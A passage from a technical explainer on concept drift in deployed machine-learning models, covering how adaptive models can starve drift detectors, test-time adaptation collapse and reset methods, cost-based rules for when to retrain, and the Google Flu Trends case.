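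The highest value that S reaches after a shift explains all three results. On average, this peak was about 5 for the smallest jumps, 33 for jumps of 0.19 to 0.25, and 19 for a jump of 0.50. The forest learns faster after a large jump, and beyond a certain jump size this reduces the total evidence. With a constant gain, a jump twice as large would leave twice as much evidence. A threshold of 50 is above the average peak for every jump, and a threshold of 8 is below it for all but the smallest. A threshold of 25 works only for jumps of intermediate size.

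Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with some of the forest's mechanisms switched off to find out which ones reduced the errors. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors relative to a completely frozen forest, the first tree replacement for 0.71%, and later replacements for 0.56%.

Even so, replacements had a large effect on the alarms. With a jump of 0.33 and a threshold of 50, the monitor detected 49 of 100 shifts when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it could replace them freely. The percentages understate the effect of replacements because they are shares of a large total. A frozen forest would make about 1,320 extra errors over 4,000 steps, so even 0.71% is about nine errors, which matters when the threshold is 50.

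In other tests, the number of changes detected depended on the type of monitor. On 1,080 simulated financial streams, the Page-Hinkley test detected 932 changes in the errors of a single ordinary tree but none in those of the adaptive forest. An external ADWIN detected 1,063 changes with the adaptive forest. ADWIN compares averages instead of adding up excess errors, so a short burst of errors can be enough to trigger it.

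The financial streams had no errors before the change, so even a short burst was easy to recognise. On real data with many ordinary errors, the problem was too many alarms. In insect sensor readings with one gradual transition, Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms with the adaptive forest and seven with a single tree. Minato and colleagues attribute the extra alarms to unnecessary tree replacements, since a new tree with little training makes extra errors that resemble a change in the data. The evidence for complete starvation therefore comes from artificial streams, and labels were assumed to arrive immediately in all the tests.

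### Whether a missed alarm matters

A missed alarm may matter even if the forest has recovered. After the largest shift in the main test, the adaptive forest returned to an accuracy of about 98.5%, so an alarm could hardly have improved its predictions. But Gower-Winter and colleagues, who ask what a drift detector is for if simple retraining on stored data often works better, argue that it should help people understand where and how the data are changing.

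In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) distinguish keeping a model accurate from monitoring the system that produces the data. A factory may need to replace a faulty sensor even if a model has learned to work with its readings. They conclude that a model's errors are generally unsuitable for monitoring the system, because how errors relate to changes in the data depends heavily on the model.

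At the shop, a software fault might make the case-closing form record every damaged parcel as a return. An adaptive model would learn the faulty labels within days. Its measured accuracy would recover completely because the shop checks it against the same labels, but the damaged parcels would keep going to the wrong team.

The objection is sound when a change affects only the model's errors, but not when somebody has to repair equipment, correct records or revise a decision because of it. For example, a hospital model that predicts antibiotic resistance might adapt smoothly to an outbreak of a new bacterial strain, but the staff would still need to know about the outbreak.

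### Adapting without labels

Some models adapt before labels arrive, or when none ever will. In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts its parameters using only the new inputs and its own predictions. A common approach, used by Tent, is to make the predictions more confident by reducing their entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the labels.

With two labels, the effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "delivery" rather than "returns", and let z = log[p/(1 − p)]. A small step of size η that reduces the entropy changes z by

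ηzp(1 − p)

Each update moves z further from zero, so the label that is already ahead gains probability, whether or not it is correct. This helps if the model's first choice is usually right, for example when photographs become slightly blurred. If the first choice is wrong, the model becomes more confident in its mistake. Different inputs share most of the model's parameters, so an update towards "delivery" on one message can also raise that label's probability on others. More messages then get that label, and their updates move the model further in the same direction. After enough updates, the model may assign nearly everything to a few classes, a failure known as collapse.

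A new class makes the problem worse, because the model has to give a doorbell message one of its three known labels. Suppose it initially assigns 50% to delivery, 30% to returns and 20% to billing. Adaptation without labels may raise the 50% towards 100%. The prediction is wrong both before and after, but the model no longer shows the uncertainty that might have prompted an employee to check it. Adaptation without labels can therefore remove the evidence of a change without correcting the errors, whereas adaptation with labels removes both.

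### When and where to reset

*RDumb* (2023) introduced a simple remedy for collapse, returning the model to its original parameters at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 batches of inputs. Resetting erases accumulated errors, but also everything useful the model has learned since deployment. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises the sharp drops in accuracy after each reset and questions whether one interval can suit every case.

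Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured these drops on a difficult image stream. About 40% of RDumb's resets reduced accuracy, by 11.6 percentage points on average, and the model then needed an average of 214 batches to recover. Their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), chooses both the time and the extent of each reset:

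1. For each batch, average the model's raw scores for every class and convert the averages into probabilities p. Calculate the concentration C, which is the sum of p log p over all classes. It is 0 if one class gets all the probability, and more negative the more evenly the probability is spread.
2. Compare C with a moving average of its earlier values. If C is higher, reset part of the model.
3. Start with the layers nearest the output, which tend to suffer first from wrong labels. The further C is above its moving average, the more layers to reset.
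4. In later updates, pull the parameters that were important under earlier conditions back towards their past average values, so that the model regains some of what it lost.

The method also compares the adapted model's predictions with those of the original model. When they disagree more often, it strengthens the pull in step 4 and updates the moving average more slowly.

The main experiments used CCC, a long stream of photographs in which one kind of corruption, such as noise or fog, is slowly replaced by another. Lim and colleagues added both reset methods to existing adaptation methods, including ETA, which has no protection against collapse, and ROID, which keeps mixing in the original parameters.

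| Method | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

On the hard stream, ETA ended up less accurate than a model that never adapted. ASR did best there, but even its best version was wrong on 78% of images, so few operators would keep it in use. The researchers also chose ASR's settings on a small part of a hard stream, where its advantage was largest.

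Both the timing and the extent of the resets contributed to the gain. In a smaller test with ROID, average accuracy over the three levels was 38.3% with the full method, 35.9% with resets at fixed intervals, and 35.4% when every reset covered the whole model. Fixed intervals did particularly badly when each corruption lasted a random length of time. On a hard stream of this kind, RDumb reduced ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

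ASR cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a stream in which one class has really become more common. The moving average adjusts to a lasting imbalance, but a sudden rush of delivery messages could still trigger a reset. Lim and colleagues argue that such false alarms do little harm, and in one test, lowering the threshold improved accuracy despite causing more unnecessary resets. About 38% of ASR's resets reduced accuracy on the difficult stream, but only by 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. A low threshold makes sense when false alarms do this little harm and waiting is riskier. On a stream of recurring corruptions, delaying resets until C was 0.01 above its moving average reduced the accuracy of ETA with ASR from 36.9% to 28.3%.

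No reset can help with the doorbell messages, however, because the original model lacks that label too.

### Estimating errors without labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for models that adapt without labels. It raises an alarm when a cautious estimate of the adapting model's average error exceeds the original model's error on familiar data by more than a set tolerance, usually five percentage points.

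The monitor estimates the error from the share of new inputs on which the model's uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. Some of these predictions will be correct, so the monitor subtracts the share of 1,000 labelled examples, set aside before deployment, on which the model exceeded the cut-off but was correct. If these shares are 30% and 8%, the estimated error is at least 22%. Adapting can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so the monitor recalculates the cut-off on the same labelled examples after every update.

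In tests on severely corrupted photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method, and it raised none when the photographs had not changed. When Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made the model collapse by setting the learning rate too high, the monitor raised an alarm soon after the model began to assign everything to one class.

This monitor can still miss a new class. If the model confidently labels doorbell messages as delivery, they stay below the cut-off and add nothing to the estimated error, so the estimate is too low and the alarm is missed. The monitor also averages over the whole period since deployment, so a long good record delays its response. Suppose the normal error is 20%, and after 1,000 normal batches the model starts getting everything wrong. Its true average error passes 25% only after another 67 batches.

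*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) uses a simpler check for collapse. At regular intervals, the adapting model reclassifies a stored bank of examples, and the system resets the model if too many of them fall into one class. If the bank contains a balanced mix of classes, a rush of delivery messages in the stream cannot by itself trigger a reset.

### A fixed reference, separate clocks and a log

An operator can avoid much of the conflict by monitoring something that does not adapt. In OWADD, for example, a fixed autoencoder is used to detect new classes while a second one adapts to drift. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2020), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, monitor a single model that is never updated, which makes small and gradual changes easier to detect. For each labelled example, they calculate the direction in which the model's parameters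 would have to move to fit it better. If nothing has changed, these directions cancel out on average. After a change in P(Y | X), they tend to point the same way, even if the error rate stays the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such a monitor alongside adaptation, for example to decide when to start adapting.

Minato and colleagues also tested a forest without internal detectors. The external monitor detected every large shift, but after the largest one this forest's accuracy was about 24 percentage points below that of the adaptive forest. It is unclear why this forest recovered so poorly, since ordinary learning had removed nearly all the excess errors in the earlier replays. A safer reference is a copy of the model that does not learn at all. The copy can run in the background while the adapting model sorts customers' messages, so that its errors don't affect them.

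With labels, the two sets of errors together reveal more than either alone.

| Frozen copy | Adapting model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More errors | Normal | The data changed and the model adapted |
| More errors | More errors | The data changed and the model has not caught up |
| Normal | More errors | The updates have damaged the model |
| Normal | Normal | No change large enough to affect the errors |

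The frozen copy needs replacing after a confirmed change, because its errors will stay high and may hide the next change, but frequent replacement also causes problems. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of continuously updated models of physical systems, warns that when conditions keep changing, repeatedly resetting a detector's thresholds can cause delays or leave it using an outdated reference.

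The model and the monitor may also check for changes at different intervals. In River, the library Minato and colleagues used, an external ADWIN checks only every 32 steps by default, while the forest's internal detectors may check at every step. With these settings, the external ADWIN missed more than half of the shifts with an error jump above 0.35. When both checked at every step, it missed fewer than 5% of the shifts with an error jump above 0.30. Slower internal detectors also helped Page-Hinkley on the financial streams, although it still did worse than with a single tree. Minato and colleagues propose delaying both tree replacements and ordinary learning until the monitor raises an alarm, but have not tested this.

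The shop could let its model learn once a night while the monitor processes every label as it arrives. CUSUM needs about 131 labels, roughly three hours' worth, to detect the policy change, so the alarm will usually come before the next update. The delay in learning adds at most about 100 errors.

If the model must learn continuously, the operator can choose the threshold by simulation. Minato and colleagues simulate shifts of every relevant size, record each peak of S, and choose a threshold low enough that at least 95% of the peaks at each size exceed it. They also check that the threshold doesn't cause too many false alarms. For error jumps of 0.20 to 0.40, this gave a threshold of about 22. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold met both requirements, although the 0.12 limit applies only to their forest and test stream.

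Finally, the operator can log the model's own updates. If an alarm comes late, a record of tree replacements can show that the forest began to respond earlier, which helps to date the change. But the forest replaced a tree about every 170 steps even when nothing had changed, so a single replacement is weak evidence, and a rise above the usual rate is more informative. For models trained by gradient descent, the updates are closely related to the directions that Zhang and colleagues monitor, so a long run of updates in the same direction can reveal a change that the model has already adapted to.

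## Retraining, resetting or adding a class: choosing the response

If the shop suspects gradual drift, it should give recent messages more weight. After an abrupt shift, it should discard the messages that the shift made obsolete and retrain the model. If a new class has appeared, it should obtain labels for that class and add it to the model. If the apparent change is only noise, it should do nothing.

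### What each mistake costs

The table below applies each response to noise, the drift in customers' wording, the new policy on damaged goods, and the doorbell messages. The noise example is a day with 62 errors instead of the usual 50, which happens by chance about once every three weeks.

| Situation | Do nothing | Weight recent messages more | Discard old messages and retrain | Add a category |
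|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Correct | Overreaction: estimates become less steady | Overreaction: the model loses valid examples | Overreaction: the category has no real content |
| Wording drifts | Underreaction: errors slowly increase | Correct | Overreaction: most old messages were still useful | Overreaction: delivery ends up with two labels |
| New policy | Underreaction: 100 extra errors a day | Underreaction: old labels keep their influence | Correct | Overreaction: returns already covers these messages |
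| Doorbells | Underreaction: 20 misrouted messages a day | Underreaction: the label is still missing | Both: the model loses valid examples and still lacks the label | Correct |

Giving recent messages more weight suits drift but is too slow for the new policy. Suppose the model gives damaged-goods messages whichever label has more weight in its training data. With a daily gain of 0.095, the old labels outweigh the new ones for about a week, during which the model misroutes 700 messages. With a gain of 0.01, this takes 69 days and the model misroutes 6,900.

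Discarding all the old data is also a crude response to the new policy. Only 10% of messages concern damaged goods, so the other 90% of the old data are still valid. The shop would do better to discard only the old damaged-goods messages or, since it knows the new rule, relabel them.

Some of these mistakes are much harder to undo than others. The shop can lower a gain that is too high, and the effects soon fade. It can reverse a needless retrain within minutes if it kept the old model, but it can't recover old messages that it deleted. Ignoring a new class can also be hard to undo. If employees file 20 doorbell messages a day under delivery for six months, the training data will contain about 3,600 wrong labels, and someone will have to reread the delivery messages to find them. An unnecessary category is easier to correct, because merging two labels takes one command. When the shop can't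 tell whether a group of messages is a new class, it is therefore safer to give the group a provisional label.

Corrupted data are a separate case. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) defines corruption as a fault that alters the inputs a model receives but not the relation it should learn. If a software fault cut off every message after 20 characters, the shop's error rate would rise much as it does after an abrupt shift. But a model retrained on the shortened messages would be wrong again as soon as someone fixed the fault. The shop should repair the fault and keep the old model.

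To use the table, the operator needs to know what has happened, and unlabelled data are often not enough to establish that. Labelling a small batch is therefore often the best first step, because it is inexpensive and does not commit the shop to any particular response.

### Katz's rule for retraining

Even with labels, the shop may be unsure whether anything has changed. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes a simple rule for this situation:

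retrain when P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

Retraining when nothing has changed has a churn cost, which includes computing, staff time and the risk that the new model is worse. Keeping an outdated model after a real shift has a bias cost.

To derive the rule, let p be the probability of a shift, C the churn cost and B the bias cost. A third cost, R, is the cost of retraining when there really was a shift, including any errors that remain afterwards. The expected costs are

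retraining: (1 − p)C + pR

keeping the model: pB

Retraining is cheaper when pB is greater than (1 − p)C + pR, which gives

p > C / (B + C − R)

If R equals C, this becomes Katz's ratio, C/B. The simple rule therefore assumes that a retrain costs the same whether or not it was warranted. Katz lists all three costs but does not state this assumption.

At the shop, a needless retrain does as much harm as 300 misrouted messages. If the next scheduled retraining is ten days away, missing the policy change would lead to 1,000 misrouted messages, so the shop should retrain once the probability of a shift passes 30%. But a warranted retrain may do more harm than a needless one, because the model has few messages labeled under the new policy to learn from. If that harm equals 600 misrouted messages, the threshold rises to 43%.

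Katz gives an example in which churn costs $1,000 and bias costs $500 a day. If the shift is certain, retraining pays when the model would otherwise stay out of date for more than two days. If the probability of a shift is only 50%, that period has to be longer than four days.

Since these costs are rough estimates, Katz recommends doubling and halving them to see whether the decision changes. Doing this to one cost at a time moves the shop's threshold from 30% to as low as 15% or as high as 60%. If the probability of a shift is 80%, the shop should retrain in all of these cases, but at 40% it needs better cost estimates. Katz also suggests assuming a higher probability of a shift around product launches and policy changes, so that retraining requires less evidence.

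Another option is to train a small second model on recent data and compare it with the deployed one. If the second model is much better, the data have probably changed and retraining should help. If both do badly, the cause may be a fault in the inputs or labels, which retraining would not fix.

The bias cost is the hardest quantity to get right because it depends on what the operator would do instead of retraining. The shop can wait one day, receive another 1,000 labels, and decide again, so it does not have to choose between retraining today and waiting ten days. CUSUM needs only about 131 labels to detect the policy change, so one more day should nearly settle the question.

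Suppose the probability of a shift is 40%. Retraining now would misroute 300 extra messages. Waiting a day would misroute no extra messages if there was no shift, and 400 if there was one, with 100 from the delay and 300 from the retraining that follows. The expected number for waiting is 160, so the shop should wait, although 40% is above the threshold of 30%. Katz's rule gives the same answer if B is 400 instead of 1,000, because the threshold is then 75%.

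### Decisions that affect later decisions

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, take later decisions into account from the start. In each period, the operator either retrains the model or keeps it. The total cost is

α × (number of retrains) + (sum of the error rates in all periods)

Here α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If the shop decides weekly whether to retrain, α is 300/7,000, or about 0.043.

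Suppose drift in the customers' wording adds 2 percentage points to the error rate for every week since the last retraining. Retraining every week costs the equivalent of 300 misrouted messages a week. With the extra errors included, the weekly total is 220 when retraining every two weeks, 240 every three weeks and 285 every four weeks. The best interval is about √(2α/g) periods, where α is the cost of one retraining, in misrouted messages, divided by the number of messages per period, and g is the rise in the error rate per period. A retraining that costs four times as much should therefore happen half as often.

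Regol and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of retrains in the best schedule over T periods:

number of retrains ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the most the error rate in any period can change when the training data come from one period later. If the limit is below 1, the operator should not retrain at all. The limit is safe but loose. In the shop's example over eight weeks, it rules out retraining only if the cost of a retrain exceeds that of 6,860 misrouted messages, although retraining loses money once its cost exceeds that of 2,800.

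An operator cannot calculate the best retraining schedule in advance, because it depends on future error rates. Regol and colleagues developed a method called UPF to forecast these rates. It fits a simple regression to the error rates of past models, based on when each model was trained, when it was used, and how the data had shifted. It then estimates the total cost of retraining and of keeping the current model, and chooses the option whose cost is lower at the 95th percentile, a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

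The table gives results for Australian electricity prices. α is 0.9 when retraining is expensive and 0.1 when it is cheap. CARA is an earlier method that also considers costs, and the last row shows the best retraining schedule in hindsight.

| Method | Retrains, expensive | Total cost, expensive | Retrains, cheap | Total cost, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% setting | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
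| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both retraining costs because its threshold does not depend on that cost. UPF adjusted to the cost, but at the lower one it still retrained less than half as often as would have been best. Over a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on the seventh. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a dataset of online reviews. Regol and colleagues report that a wrong estimate of α did little harm.

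These results support including the cost of retraining in the decision, but they don't show that forecasting is better than a well-set alarm. The ADWIN versions used fixed settings of 5% and 50%, but an operator could raise the threshold when retraining is expensive. UPF also relies on patterns in past error rates, so it suits drift that continues much as before. Those patterns provide little information about the shop's first policy change or first new product.

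Another option is recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities without retraining it. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.661 over nine years for a model retrained every year, and 0.641 for one retrained once and recalibrated twice. The paper gives total costs of 45 and 12, but at its stated costs of 5 per retrain and 1 per recalibration, the second total should be 7. Recalibration usually leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so it can correct overconfident probabilities but not poor rankings.

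A policy can also learn from experience when to update a model, although the evidence for this is weak. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) describes such a policy, trained on flight delays. It updated the model in only 1.6% of periods and had a better F1 score than fixed schedules, but the balanced accuracy of every policy that updated the model was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The learned policy made about 8 updates when its reward was based on the F1 score and about 169 when it was based on accuracy, so how strongly a system reacts can depend heavily on how its operator measures success.

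### Schedules against alarms

*When to Retrain* compares three common policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The first retrains on a fixed schedule, the second when the recent error rate passes a threshold, and the third when ADWIN detects a change in the errors. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. In the main tests, a new model took effect 11, 105 or 520 steps after the decision to retrain, and the old model made predictions until then. The runs used artificial streams of 10,000 steps, in which a change started halfway through, and streams built from network traffic and loan records.

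The most important factor was whether the model also learned from each new label between retrains. If it did, none of the three policies beat never retraining by a practical margin, which the study defines as more than 2 percentage points and sufficiently large relative to the variation between runs. None of the 54 comparisons between policies met this standard. On the loan data, never retraining was slightly more accurate than scheduled retraining (71.5% against 70.2%), because each scheduled retrain used a small sample of recent data and discarded what the model had learned before.

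Without these updates, the choice of policy mattered a lot. The table shows accuracy on the artificial streams after the change. Under recurring drift, the stream switched between two concepts every 1,000 steps.

| Policy | Abrupt shift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
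| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule beat ADWIN by 9.0 points (calculated from unrounded figures) under abrupt shift and by 16.0 points under gradual drift. The error threshold beat the schedule by 4.1 points under recurring drift, but this difference was not statistically significant.

It would be a mistake to conclude that schedules are generally better than alarms, because both alarms had unsuitable settings. The error threshold was 27%, only 3.2 points above the normal error rate of 23.8%. The study reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the normal rate, which makes the threshold look safe. But that figure describes the variation between whole runs. The policy used the error rate over the last 200 steps, whose standard error is

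√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200) = 0.030

The threshold was only about one standard error above normal, so a stable stream would exceed it about 14% of the time. With 25 separate 200-step windows before the change, at least one false trigger was almost certain. With the shortest of the three delays, this policy used an average of 11.7 retrains before the change and none after it.

Lengthening the delay to 520 steps raised accuracy after an abrupt shift from 49.3% to 71.7%, about as high as with the schedule. The system could not start a new retrain while another was in progress, so the longer delay prevented many false triggers and left some of the budget for later. The policy's main problem was therefore false alarms, and a higher threshold might have solved it without the delay.

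ADWIN had the opposite problem. Its window held 500 steps, while the gradual change took 1,000. If the error rate rises steadily from 24% to 50% over 1,000 steps, the older and newer halves of the window differ by only about 7 points. By the basic formula, ADWIN at the study's setting signals a change only when the difference exceeds about 23 points. After the transition, the window contains only new data, so there is no change left to detect. Even an abrupt rise of 26 points is only slightly above the threshold, which may explain why ADWIN detected the shift in some runs and missed it in others.

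The design also favoured the schedule because it gave the policies equal budgets but did not penalise them for each retrain they used. Under gradual drift, ADWIN used only 30% of its budget, which would count in its favour if each retrain were expensive. Long delays, however, can make the schedule miss retrains. With 20 retrains in 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps, but a delay of 520 steps blocks every second one. Training and deployment should therefore take less time than the interval between retrains.

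The finding about continuous updates is more convincing, but it also has limits. The model was a linear classifier, for which updates and full retrains use the same method. A deep network may forget more when it learns from one example at a time, or gain more from a full retrain. The labels also arrived immediately, whereas at the shop the first label under a new policy arrives only after 3,000 messages. That delay is more than half of the 5,000 steps after the change in the artificial streams, and continuous updates cannot prevent the errors made during it.

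The study also gives an example of when not to react. In a credit-card transaction dataset that was considered and rejected for the study, 190 of 428 input features had shifted, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. ADWIN still used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

### Testing a new model before relying on it

A retrained model can be worse than the old one, especially if the alarm was false or the new data were faulty. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a system that retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the training data have labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but the conditions are not all met, it alerts a person. A new model first handles 20% of the inputs and then all of them, while the old one stays in reserve. If the new model does worse, the system rolls back to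 the old one.

The researchers compared this system with simpler policies on 13 streams. They scored each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for each action, measured in errors. When the penalty for a retrain was one error, either retraining on a schedule or retraining after every ADWIN alarm scored best on every stream, sometimes tied with other policies. With so small a penalty, a policy could gain little by avoiding retrains. On a stream of poker hands with almost no drift, the schedule made 379 useless retrains and lost only 379 points. With a penalty of 300 errors per retrain, as at the shop, it would lose about 114,000.

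When the penalty for each retrain rose to the equivalent of 200 errors, the schedule fell from first to fifth of six in the average ranking. On four streams, the cautious system beat the schedule, the ADWIN policy and doing nothing, but only within a limited range of penalties on each. On the streams with known change times, it also made far fewer unnecessary retrains, retraining before the true change only an eighth to a third as often as the ADWIN policy.

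Testing a new model has a drawback too, because the old one continues to make errors during the trial. When retraining required few resources, removing the trial improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. At the shop, the first stage of the trial would last about 4,500 messages, including the three-day wait for labels. The old model would handle 80% of them and make about 360 extra errors after the policy change. A trial is worthwhile only if bad retrains are common or harmful enough to justify these extra errors.

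The system scored below the policies that simply retrained on the stream with corrupted inputs, even though it restored old models as intended and protection against corruption was a main reason for including rollbacks. However, the corruption lasted until the end of the stream, which favours models that adapt to it. A temporary fault would better test whether rollbacks help, because a model that had adapted to the fault would have to adapt back when it ended.

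### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known model that first missed a change and later gave estimates that were far too high. From 2008, it used counts of Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. In spring 2009, a new H1N1 strain caused a pandemic outside the usual flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that the model's estimate of the additional illness in this first wave was 3% of the figure from official surveillance.

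The relation between searches and flu had changed. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that people searched less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and these searches made up a large part of the model. Google launched a revised model in September 2009, with about 160 search terms instead of about 40. Its estimates for the first wave had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures, compared with 0.29 for the original model. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the revised model's training data included that wave.

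In the 2012–13 season, the revised model's estimate of additional illness was 2.7 times the official figure. The model's critics do not establish that Google had overreacted to the pandemic. Olson and colleagues write that the revised model seemed prone to errors in the opposite direction, possibly because news coverage changed how people searched and when they went to the doctor. They add that the causes are hard to identify because Google did not disclose the search terms.

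Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt the explanation based on news coverage because the estimates had also been much too high the previous season. They attribute the problem at least partly to changes in Google's search engine and to the decision not to use earlier official reports in the estimates. Cook and colleagues, who include Google employees, describe the 2009 revision as a planned annual update, so it may not have been a reaction to the missed wave. The revised model was still in use more than three years later, so its errors in 2012–13 could reflect too little updating after 2009 rather than too much in that year.

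Google revised the model again in 2013 to reduce the effect of sudden spikes in news coverage. The following season, its estimates were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak estimate was about 30% above the official figure. Lazer and colleagues could not tell whether the new model captured the relation between searches and flu better or had simply lowered all its estimates.

They also tested a correction based on official figures from previous weeks and the model's recent errors. It reduced the average error from 0.211 to 0.085 percentage points. The national data covered too few weeks for this difference to be statistically significant, but the improvement across regions was significant. The model's errors tended to persist from one week to the next, so regular small corrections could remove much of the error even though nobody had identified its cause.
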